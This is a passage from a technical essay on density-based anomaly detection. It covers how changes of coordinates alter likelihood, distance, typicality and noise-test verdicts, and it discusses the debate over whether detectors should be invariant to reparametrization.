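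Density scoring correctly identifies grey as the rarest colour in the picture, but that is the wrong answer for anyone who wants to find whatever looks out of place. A small change in how the camera records brightness could also reverse the result. If the camera stretched the brightest values threefold in each colour channel, the density of white would fall by a factor of 27, to about 0.00004, and white would become the least dense colour.

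Le Lan and Dinh point out that image data usually go through several steps of this kind before reaching a detector. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors for the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for checking colour, and software later adjusts the range of brightness or shrinks the image. Few people who train a density model on the resulting images know all of these steps.

### Scores based on distance or reconstruction

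Many detectors never compute a density but still depend on coordinates. A common one scores a point by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. One person is 2.10 m tall, and the nearest neighbour weighs the same but is 20 cm shorter. Another is of average height but unusually heavy, and the nearest neighbour is the same height but 3 kg lighter. With heights in metres, the distances are 0.2 and 3, so the heavy person looks more isolated. Switching to centimetres changes the distances to 20 and 3, which makes the tall person look more isolated instead.

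A change of units like this would not affect density scoring. With enough data, nearest-neighbour distance ranks points within the normal data almost exactly as density does, because neighbours are closer together where density is higher. Nonlinear maps then change both rankings in the same way.

An autoencoder's score also depends on how it measures distance. If it reconstructs a jet mass of 500 GeV as 510 and one of 50 GeV as 60, the two errors are equal in GeV. In logarithms, the error on the lighter jet is about nine times as large before squaring. The choice of coordinates also affects training, which mainly reduces the errors that add most to the loss. This may partly explain why the logarithm hurt the autoencoder more than the flow. Fraser, Homiller and colleagues studied variational autoencoders on jets and found that performance depended strongly on the training settings, and that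 the best settings for one kind of signal were not the best for another.

The Mahalanobis distance is less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. It measures how many standard deviations a point lies from the mean, taking into account how the coordinates vary together. For a point x, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, its square is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). An invertible linear map A turns x − μ into A(x − μ) and Σ into AΣAᵀ. The factors of A cancel, so converting units or rotating the axes doesn't change the distance.

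Nonlinear maps do change how many standard deviations a reading lies from the mean, and they can reverse which of two readings is farther out. In the earlier example with Z and its exponential X, z = −3 lies 3 standard deviations from the mean of Z, and z = 1.8 lies 1.8 away. X has a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the same two readings lie 0.74 and 2.04 standard deviations from the mean of X.

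The table shows which changes of coordinates can alter the ranking that each score gives.

| Score | Rotating the axes | Changing the units of one axis | Nonlinear stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact density | No | No | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | No | Yes |
| Gaussian that ignores correlations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |

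Even a rotation can therefore matter for methods that treat each axis separately. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, measured this in language models, which represent text internally as long lists of numbers. Rotating these lists and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. The study's score estimates whether a retrieved document contains the evidence needed to answer a question, so it is not an anomaly score, but part of its calculation shuffles each internal coordinate separately. Across five models and three subject areas, rotations changed a median of 26% of the score's yes-or-no decisions. Repeating the calculation with a different random shuffle and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions, so the randomness of the shuffle did not cause the changes. Scores designed to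 ignore rotations stayed the same.

### Features from neural networks

Many recent detectors estimate the density of an image's features instead of its pixels. Features are the few hundred or thousand numbers that an encoder, a trained neural network, computes from the image. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, applied the same kind of density model to features from several encoders. The normal images came from ImageNet-1K, a collection with a thousand categories, and the anomalies came from four other collections.

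The average AUROC ranged from 0.638 with the MAE encoder to 0.952 with ViT. MAE and DINO are especially useful to compare because they share the same architecture, training images and number of features (768). MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and DINO by producing matching outputs for different views of the same image. DINO's average AUROC was 0.872. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, density scoring reached 0.867 with DINO but only 0.414 with MAE, which is worse than guessing.

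Changing the detector mattered much less. Density, nearest-neighbour distance and a third score came within three percentage points of each other on average with each of the three encoders trained without labels. In a medical test with healthy tissue as normal and tumours as anomalies, density scoring achieved 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

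However, an encoder changes the coordinates and also reduces an image to far fewer numbers, which can discard the details that distinguish an anomaly. Comparisons between encoders therefore cannot separate the effect of coordinates from the effect of lost information.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 anomaly scores on features from two types of network. With convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on the classifier's outputs did best on anomalies similar to the normal data, and scores based on the geometry of the features did best on very different ones. With fine-tuned vision transformers, scores based on reconstruction error or on what remains outside the main directions of the features were among the best regardless of how much the anomalies differed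 from the normal data.

One version of the Mahalanobis distance first rescales each list of features to length 1, which is a nonlinear change. It beat the ordinary version in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers. On models trained on ImageNet, it was the best of all the scores in 34% of cases, against 6% for the ordinary version. Here too, the change of coordinates loses some information, because the rescaling discards the length of each list.

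### Coordinates or training?

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, although they did not set out to study it. They trained diffusion models on the features of ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to classify the normal images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it can be run as an invertible map between the features and Gaussian noise. Like a flow, it therefore gives each image two densities, one in feature coordinates and one in noise coordinates, which differ only in the correction for volume.

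The table gives AUROCs for three sets of normal images. In each pair, the first number is for "near" anomalies, from collections similar to the normal one, and the second is for "far" anomalies, from very different collections.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density, feature coordinates | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Diffusion density, noise coordinates | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
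| Gaussian that ignores correlations | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

Switching from feature to noise coordinates raised the AUROC by about 7 percentage points on ImageNet-200 and by 1 or 2 on CIFAR-10, and slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100. These effects of the coordinates are real but modest compared with the 35 points the autoencoder lost when physicists took logarithms.

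The choice of density estimator mattered more. On the CIFAR-10 features, a classical kernel estimator, which places a small bump of probability on each training point, scored 0.596 on near anomalies and 0.608 on far ones. The diffusion model scored 0.873 and 0.917 in the same coordinates. Training time mattered too. In an example that Järve and colleagues plot, the density in feature coordinates could not separate normal images from anomalies after 59 rounds of training, but it could after about 2,000.

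The features also worked on the pair of datasets where Glow had failed. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and the house numbers in SVHN as anomalies, the diffusion density reached an AUROC of 0.933, whereas PixelCNN++ had scored 0.158 on pixels. The encoder had learned from CIFAR-10's category labels, so people had already specified which differences between images matter.

On ImageNet-200, the diffusion density did little better than guessing on near anomalies, and a plain Gaussian beat it on both near and far anomalies. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or poorly trained for 200 categories. The model may also have been accurate, if the true density of these features does not separate the anomalies well. The AUROC alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a cruder density model can sometimes detect anomalies better than an accurate one.

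Ding and colleagues' results favour the first explanation. Their diffusion model reached an average AUROC of 0.832 on features from ResNet-50d, a larger network of the same family, when the normal images spanned a thousand categories. They also trained models on features from another encoder, DINOv2, varying the number of layers, the learning rate and the length of training. The models that fitted the normal data better also detected anomalies better, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found cases where the opposite was true. So a better density model helps in some coordinates but may not in others.

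### Tables of ordinary measurements

Density scoring often works well on data that people have already organized into columns. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tables in ADBench, a standard benchmark. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and ranked first or second on 40% of the tables. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on one table, yeast, but most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5 there.

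The data was prepared for the flow only by subtracting each column's median and dividing by a measure of its spread. This is a linear map, so it leaves the ranking by exact density unchanged. The flow, a design called NICE, stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking is also the same in the original columns and in the flow's Gaussian coordinates.

Kim and colleagues attribute the good results to the small number of columns, usually under 100, and to weaker correlations than those between neighbouring pixels. The choice of columns probably helps too. People who compile medical or industrial measurements tend to record quantities they expect to be informative, on scales they find convenient. A density model trained on such a table benefits from that knowledge even when no anomalies are labelled.

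## Is typical likelihood a better test than high likelihood, or were the models simply inaccurate?

Although Glow gave house numbers high likelihoods, the images it generated never looked like house numbers. Its densities may have been right, in which case a detector should perhaps test for typical likelihood instead of high likelihood. Or they may have been wrong in a way that could not be detected from its samples or its likelihood on held-out images.

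### Why Gaussian draws almost never land near the peak

The case for typical likelihood starts from the fact that, in high-dimensional space, nearly all samples can fall far from the point of highest density. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre, where the density is about 10 to the power 667 times the density at a distance of 55.4. Yet about 95% of samples fall between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre, and fewer than one in 100 trillion fall within 50.

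The reason is that mass is density times volume. Doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷², so far more of the volume is far from the centre than near it. A thin shell at distance r holds a mass proportional to r³⁰⁷¹ × exp(−r²/2). The first factor grows with distance and the second shrinks, and their product peaks at √3,071, or about 55.4. In d dimensions, nearly all draws lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the centre, a result called the Gaussian annulus theorem.

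Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but draws from the distribution never resemble it. They conjectured that models of photographs behave the same way. In an earlier result of theirs that fits this idea, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the model generate one.

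### The typicality test

Their remedy was to flag points whose density is unusual in either direction. The yardstick is the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. (For continuous data its full name is differential entropy.) A sequence of N points belongs to the typical set if the average of −log p over the sequence lies within a small distance ε of H. As N grows, this average converges to H, so the typical set comes to hold nearly all the probability. A test for a single point sets N to 1 and flags x if

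|−log p(x) − H| > ε.

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the left side equals half of |‖x‖² − d|, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. It is zero at a distance of √d. In 3,072 dimensions, it is 1,536 nats (natural-log units) at the centre. For ordinary draws, −log p(x) has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so a threshold of 77 nats flags about 5% of them and also flags the centre. Density scoring with the same false alarm rate flags only points more than about 56.6 from the centre, so it does not flag the centre, which it scores as the most normal point.

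The mathematical guarantee, however, concerns long sequences. It carries over to a single point of a high-dimensional Gaussian because the point's coordinates are independent, so they act like a long sequence. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so the log-densities of photographs need not cluster around one value. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) plots a model's log-probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet test images. Greyscale images form a second peak at much higher probability than the main one. A test centred on the average would tend to flag these images, even though they belong to the dataset.

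Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H from the training images and set ε on held-out normal images, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%. They mostly tested batches of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It failed on some other pairs of datasets, such as clothing and letters, where a PixelCNN trained on clothing flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same spread of likelihoods as held-out faces, and the CIFAR-10 average was even closer to the training average than the held-out average was. No test based on that likelihood alone can reliably tell CIFAR-10 images from held-out faces.

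A detector usually has to judge one input at a time, which is harder. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, scored single images with another flow. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, switching from density scoring to typicality raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.887 when house numbers were the anomalies, but lowered it from 0.635 to 0.363 when faces were. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, mixed CIFAR-10 with house numbers and found that the images a typicality test flagged most strongly were mostly simple CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. Kim and colleagues found that plain likelihood beat typicality on every overall measure across the 47 tables of ordinary measurements in ADBench.

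### Typicality in other coordinates

The typicality test also depends on coordinates. A map f adds log |det J(x)| to −log p(x) and adds the average of log |det J| to the entropy. The quantity inside the bars therefore changes by

log |det J(x)| − average of log |det J|.

This difference is zero for a linear map. A nonlinear map raises or lowers a point's score depending on whether it stretches the point's neighbourhood more or less than average.

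After the percentile map to a uniform cube, every log-density is 0 and so is the entropy. As Le Lan and Dinh show, the test statistic is then 0 for every point and every batch, so the test never flags anything. The centre of the Gaussian, which was 39 standard deviations from typical, maps to the middle of the cube and passes. The point swap exchanges the log-densities of two points without changing the distribution or its entropy. If only one of them was typical before the swap, their test results are exchanged too.

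A typicality test also fails on Le Lan and Dinh's example, in which a ball of normal points with a density of 0.1 is surrounded by points with a density of 1, if the ball holds less than half of the probability. The entropy lies between the two values of −log p, closer to the value that holds more of the mass, so the normal points are farther from it than the points around them.

### Is there a reason to prefer the typical set?

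Zhang and colleagues object to typicality even in fixed coordinates. Its supporters treat anything outside the typical set as suspect because that set is small and holds nearly all the probability, but other sets have both properties. If a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. A sequence of 100 heads is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one 75-head sequence in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size that holds slightly more probability. By the supporters' argument, the sequence that was removed is now the anomaly.

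The members of the typical set are nearly equally probable, unlike those of rival sets, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that should matter for a detector. A supporter of typicality could answer that nobody judges sequences one by one. The roughly 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with exactly 75 heads together have a 9% chance, while 100 heads has a chance of about 3 in 10 trillion. This is a good answer if the number of heads is what matters. But someone chose to group the sequences by that feature, and a different grouping would make different sequences stand out.

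### What if house numbers have zero density?

Zhang and colleagues think the models were inaccurate. They argue that one would not expect to draw an image of a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws. If so, house numbers lie outside that distribution's support, where the true density is zero. A perfect density model would then give zero density to every house number and positive density to normal images, so density scoring would reach an AUROC of 1.

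A point outside the support has zero density in any coordinates, because dividing zero by a Jacobian determinant still gives zero. Le Lan and Dinh's maps can reorder points inside the support, but they cannot give a point outside it a higher density than one inside.

On this view Glow could never have been a perfect model of CIFAR-10, because it gives every image positive density. It maps each image to a point of a Gaussian, whose density is positive everywhere. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. They point out that if the supports were separate, a perfect model's average log-likelihood for house numbers would be minus infinity, whereas real models give finite averages.

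A very small error in a density model can make it fail at detecting anomalies. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 images that never occur. A perfect model gives each normal image a probability of one in a million. Suppose a model instead puts 1% of the total probability on the images that never occur. Each of them gets one in a million, and each normal image gets slightly less, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. Yet the average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.01 nats, from −13.82 to −13.83, and 99 out of 100 generated images are still normal. If only 100 images never occur, moving 0.01% of the probability onto them causes the same drop in AUROC.

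Glow's gap of 3,300 bits could arise the same way if CIFAR-10 images fill a region at least 2^3,300 times as large as the one house numbers fill. Over 3,072 dimensions, this means the house-number region is a little less than half as wide in each. Zhang and colleagues find a large difference in volume plausible, because there are many more ways to fill an image with texture than to make it smooth.

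They also trained PixelCNN++ on pictures of clothing in two ways, five times each. Ordinary training, which maximizes the likelihood of the clothing, gave an AUROC of 0.097 with handwritten digits as anomalies. When training also lowered the likelihood of digits, the AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So the network can represent a distribution that separates the two sets. Ordinary training doesn't find it, perhaps because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model for giving real data too little probability but hardly penalizes it for putting a little probability elsewhere.

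This experiment doesn't establish that the second model was closer to the true distribution. Its held-out likelihood on the clothing was slightly worse, which gives no reason to prefer it, and its training used the same anomalies it had to detect. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) offers a more specific account of model error, in which flows learn local pixel correlations that are not unique to the training images.

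### What if the supports overlap?

Zhang and colleagues draw two further consequences from the idea that house numbers could lie inside the support of CIFAR-10, and they treat both as reasons to doubt it. Their Proposition 2 covers any out-distribution Q that puts some probability inside the support of the normal distribution P. A detector that never raises a false alarm must accept everything in that support as normal, so it will miss some anomalies. Perfect detection is therefore impossible, even with exact knowledge of P.

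A wrong model can also detect anomalies better than a perfect one. Suppose normal data has density p and anomalies have density q. If the ratio p(x)/q(x) has a finite integral, we can build a false model whose density is proportional to it. Scoring points by their density under this model ranks them by the ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more anomalies at any given false alarm rate. The perfect model ranks points by p instead, and it does worse if that ranking leads to different decisions.

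Three outcomes are enough to show this:

| Outcome | Normal data | Anomalies | False model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 64% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 21% |

The perfect model ranks A as the most normal outcome, although anomalies produce A more often than normal data does. Its AUROC is 0.42, counting ties as half. The false model ranks B as the most normal and A as the least normal, and its AUROC is 0.62.

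To show the effect with images, Zhang and colleagues needed data whose true density they knew, so they took a Glow model already trained on CIFAR-10 and treated its distribution as the true one. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 rounds, and used celebrity faces as anomalies. The smaller model fitted the data worse than the true distribution did, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.96. The difference is small, but training the smaller model until it matched the true density would have lowered its AUROC to 0.96.

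Neither consequence makes overlap implausible. Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. Both have positive density everywhere, so their supports overlap completely and Proposition 2 applies. But normal points lie about 55 from the centre and anomalies about 28, so a cut-off at 40 almost never makes a mistake, and the unavoidable error is too small to notice. Scoring by density, even the exact density, ranks the anomaly as more normal in nearly every pair of one normal point and one anomaly, because anomalies lie closer to the peak. A typicality test separates the two groups almost perfectly.

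Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports of real image sets are separate. They argue that adding any Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, and that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside the support. Their reply removes the guarantee of perfect detection, but a positive density can still be tiny. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from every noiseless CIFAR-10 image by about 20 grey levels per value, the noise needed to produce that difference multiplies the density by about exp(−614,400). A perfect model would still rank the house number far below ordinary images. To reverse the order, a map would have to stretch space over 10^80 times more around the ordinary images than around the house number in each of the 3,072 coordinates.

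This calculation depends on the assumed difference of 20 grey levels, which nobody can check. CIFAR-10 includes photographs of trucks, and a blurred close-up of a number painted on a truck door might be hard to tell from a house number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of separate supports is untestable.

Model error very probably contributed to Glow's result, since such a small amount can cause the failure and no flow of this kind can assign zero density. But removing that error would fix density scoring only for anomalies that normal data could never produce, and many anomalies are not of that kind. For example, a thief may use a stolen card to buy ordinary groceries, and the record of that payment could be identical to a legitimate one.

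### Simple images and entropy

Neither explanation so far accounts directly for the lopsidedness of the failure: models trained on CIFAR-10 prefer house numbers, but models trained on house numbers don't prefer CIFAR-10. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain it by splitting the average log-likelihood into two parts. For data from a distribution Q and a model with density p,

average of log p over Q = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

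Here KL(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the model, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q itself. For normal data from P and a perfect model, the divergence is zero and the average is −H(P). Subtracting one average from the other gives the anomalies' advantage:

H(P) − H(Q) − KL(Q‖P).

If this is positive, a perfect model gives anomalies the higher log-likelihood on average. That happens when the anomalies' entropy is lower than the normal data's by more than the divergence. CIFAR-10 images are more varied and complex than house numbers, so they presumably have higher entropy. If house numbers are the normal data and CIFAR-10 images are the anomalies, the entropy difference helps the detector.

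In the example with the two Gaussians, the anomalies have 2,129 nats less entropy than the normal data, and the divergence is 977 nats. The anomalies' log-density is therefore 1,152 nats higher on average, so a typical anomaly has about 10 to the power 500 times the density of a typical normal point. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, to show that when one anomaly is paired with one normal point, the anomaly has the higher density in at least 99.8% of pairs.

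The formula also explains why the typicality test sometimes fails. The test compares a point's negative log-likelihood with the entropy of the normal data, but doesn't account for the entropy of the incoming data. Anomalies with low entropy and a large divergence can therefore have the same average log-likelihood as normal data and pass the test.

The decomposition holds for both accurate and inaccurate models, so it cannot show which kind Glow was. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how much each term contributed, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Later experiments have tested the idea indirectly.

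Kim and Yoon raised the entropy of house-number images by adding random noise. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from well below 0.5 to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels. A person would hardly notice this change, so the likelihood clearly responds far more to fine texture than to what an image depicts.

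Adding noise only to anomalies would require having already identified them. Kim and Yoon therefore added noise to every image, and more of it the less an image resembled the normal ones. They measured resemblance by comparing features from a network trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. But feeding the flow only the noise gave 0.994, and using the resemblance score without any flow gave 0.995, so the detection on this pair came from the ImageNet features.

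Another experiment used random numbers in place of the resemblance score. These numbers separated the normal images (house numbers) from the anomalies (CIFAR-10) only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.76. Adding noise according to these numbers and then scoring with the flow raised the AUROC to 0.82. The flow therefore added information, but its plain likelihood had reached 0.997 on the same pair without any noise.

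Kim and colleagues extended the decomposition to show the effect of dimension. If the coordinates are independent and each contributes a similar entropy difference, the anomalies' advantage grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. In the Gaussian example, density scoring has an AUROC of 0.30 with one coordinate and practically 0 with 3,072. To test this on images, they reduced each image to a set of roughly independent components. When CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories) was the normal data and house numbers were the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the roles reversed, the same reduction in components lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862. Dropping components also discards information, which could explain the fall but not the rise.

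### The entropy difference depends on the coordinates

A change of coordinates can alter the entropy term of the decomposition but not the divergence. The divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)), and the Jacobian determinant cancels in that ratio. Differential entropy shifts by the average of log |det J|, taken over P for the normal data and over Q for the anomalies, so the difference between their entropies can also change.

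The two Gaussians show how far it can change. Suppose one person replaces each coordinate with its percentile in the normal data, and another uses percentiles from a narrower bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both maps are invertible.

| Coordinates | Entropy of normal data minus entropy of anomalies | Divergence | Anomalies' advantage in average log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,129 | 977 | 1,152 |
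| Percentiles of the normal data | 977 | 977 | 0 |
| Percentiles of a narrower bell curve | −175 | 977 | −1,152 |

Density scoring fails in the original coordinates, where the anomalies have lower entropy than the normal data, and succeeds in the last row, where they have higher entropy. The anomalies and their divergence from the normal data are the same throughout. The claim that simple images get high likelihoods therefore depends on representing images as pixel brightness. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest looking for representations with lower entropy before scoring by likelihood, but lowering the entropy alone is not enough. For example, halving every coordinate lowers both entropies by 2,129 nats without changing the ranking.

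The entropy of discrete data doesn't depend on coordinates, so the entropy explanation avoids this problem for PixelCNN once the grid of possible pixel values is fixed. PixelCNN also assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so the failure doesn't require continuous data.

### Checking whether the noise looks like noise

A flow also provides a test that doesn't use an image's likelihood. If the flow is perfect and the image is normal, the flow maps the image to 3,072 values that should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A vector of all ones fails this test, even though its length of 55.4 gives it exactly typical density.

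Bomatter and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It uses two tests. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the 3,072 values with a bell curve. The other test splits the sequence into frequencies to detect patterns in the values' order, since independent values have no dominant frequency. The detector expresses each result as a percentile among held-out normal images and takes the higher one as its score. The table gives AUROCs for single images, with one flow for each set of normal images.

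| Normal images | Anomalies | Density scoring | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The noise test was also the best on average at detecting CIFAR-10 images spoiled by blur, fog and other defects, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for density scoring. Its main weakness was plain backgrounds, because the flow left visible traces of them in the noise even for normal CIFAR-10 images. The test therefore wrongly flagged some normal images.

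Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, had proposed a similar test six years earlier. They took its success as a sign that a model can be well calibrated even when likelihood tests based on it fail. They also found that density scoring can fail with a simple Gaussian model, so the problem is not limited to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that such tests may succeed by compensating for errors in the model. The results fit both interpretations, because a test that uses more than the likelihood can help whether the likelihood is right or wrong.

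The point swap does affect the noise test. Suppose a flow maps one image to an ordinary draw, which passes the test, and another to the vector of ones, which fails. After the two points are swapped in noise space, the noise still follows a standard Gaussian overall, so the combined map is another perfect flow with the same false alarm rate. But the two images' test results are reversed.

Rotating the noise space can change the result of the noise test, because that test examines each coordinate and their order. A standard Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation, and a random rotation makes any fixed vector of length 55.4 almost impossible to tell from an ordinary draw. Density scoring and typicality use only a vector's length in noise space, so the rotation doesn't affect them.

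Bomatter and colleagues' method, flow matching, moves points between noise and images along paths learned from straight lines. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training leads to one particular map among all the perfect flows. That map depends on the coordinates of the images. If someone rotated the 3,072 pixel axes before training, the ideal noise vectors would rotate with them, and the test could give different results. After a random rotation, the test could detect little beyond noise vectors of unusual length. Most of its advantage over typicality therefore comes from the pixel axes, where neighbouring values belong to neighbouring parts of a picture.

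Bomatter and colleagues prove that held-out normal images are enough to control the false alarm rate. They give no such guarantee for the rate of missed anomalies, because that rate depends on how the anomalies are distributed.

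## Should an anomaly detector give the same verdict in every coordinate system?

Density scoring, the typicality test and the noise test can all reverse a verdict when the data's coordinates change. This is a fault only if a detector should reach the same verdict in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh think it should. They state as a principle that, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, a detector's result should stay the same under every continuous, invertible reparametrization.

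Let P be the distribution of normal data, and let A(P) be the set of points that a detector flags once it has unlimited data from P. A map f turns P into a new distribution, f(P), and moves the flagged points to f(A(P)). The principle then requires

A(f(P)) = f(A(P)).

A detector gives the same verdict in every coordinate system if it flags the same points whether the data are converted before it is applied or the flagged points are converted afterwards. Density scoring breaks this rule when Z follows a bell curve and X = e^Z, because it flags z = −3 on Z but passes the same reading, x = e^−3, on X.

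### The label belongs to the object

Le Lan and Dinh argue from classification. The numbers in a photograph of a dog depend on the lighting, lens, sensor and camera position. In probability notation, the observation is x = X(ω), where ω is the underlying outcome (here the dog) and X is the process that turns it into numbers. The label "dog" describes ω. If an invertible function f rewrites the picture as f(x), the new picture contains the same information about the same dog, so it should get the same label. Given a perfect classifier c for the original pictures, we can therefore classify the rewritten ones perfectly by undoing f and then applying c.

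Suppose the task is to pick out the points in space more than 1 unit from the origin. The rule is x₁² + x₂² + x₃² > 1 in Cartesian coordinates and r > 1 in spherical coordinates, where r is the distance from the origin. Both rules select the same points. Practitioners already rely on this when they train classifiers on compressed image files, features from another network or even encrypted data, and keep the original labels.

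Le Lan and Dinh accept that a good representation helps a classifier learn from limited data, but they say this advantage should fade as the data grow. They think the same should hold for anomaly detection, since it also sorts objects into two groups. People who use density scoring rarely justify their choice of input coordinates, which suggests that they also see being an anomaly as a property of the object. For example, a card payment is fraudulent or legitimate whether the bank records the amount or its logarithm.

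The analogy holds as far as the objects go, but a classifier can estimate a quantity that doesn't depend on the units, which a detector trained on normal data lacks. Suppose a classifier predicts whether someone has diabetes by a majority vote among the people nearest in height and weight. With a small sample, measuring height in centimetres instead of metres changes who is nearest and may change the prediction. With unlimited data, the classifier can use thousands of people with almost exactly the same height and weight as that person. The vote then reflects the share of diabetics at that height and weight, which is the same in any units.

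A nearest-neighbour anomaly detector has no labels to count, so it can only measure how far away the neighbours are. That distance depends on the coordinates, however much data there is. A classifier counts both labels in the same small region, so the region's volume cancels when one count is divided by the other, but the detector has only one count and must divide it by a volume.

So someone can agree that a payment's status doesn't depend on how the bank records it, and still doubt that a detector can work out that status from the distribution of normal payments alone. Anyone who knows the transformation f can get consistent verdicts by converting every reading back to the original coordinates and scoring its density there. But this gives the original coordinates a special role, which the principle doesn't allow, because the detector receives only the rewritten data.

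### Why the reviewers objected

Reviewers for the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper. Abu Zaid (2022), in the appliedAI TransferLab commentary *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, reports that they credited the paper for challenging current practice but rejected it mainly because they disagreed with the principle. The commentary dates this to ICLR 2020, but evanzd's *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2021 OpenReview Data* lists the paper among the 2021 submissions, with ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 4 against a conference average of 5.37.

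Abu Zaid sides with the reviewers, partly because methods that break the principle have succeeded. Shell No5 similarly sees no clear benefit in making a detector independent of coordinates when another detector works well in some coordinates and badly in others. This is a fair practical point, but it doesn't resolve much of the disagreement. Density scoring did well on tables of medical and industrial measurements whose columns people had carefully chosen, and Le Lan and Dinh never denied that some coordinates suit some anomalies.

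Abu Zaid also points out that the principle covers only invertible changes, while many real features are not invertible. Network intrusion detectors, for example, often record just a few statistics for each connection. A hostile connection and a harmless one can have identical statistics, in which case no verdict based on them is right for both.

The commentary's main objection is mathematical, and it is much harder to answer.

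### Percentiles fixed in advance

The objection starts with the scientists whose instrument records only percentiles. If they initially give each of the ten intervals a 10% chance of being the sparse one, Bayes' rule still gives each interval a 10% chance after they observe a million particles.

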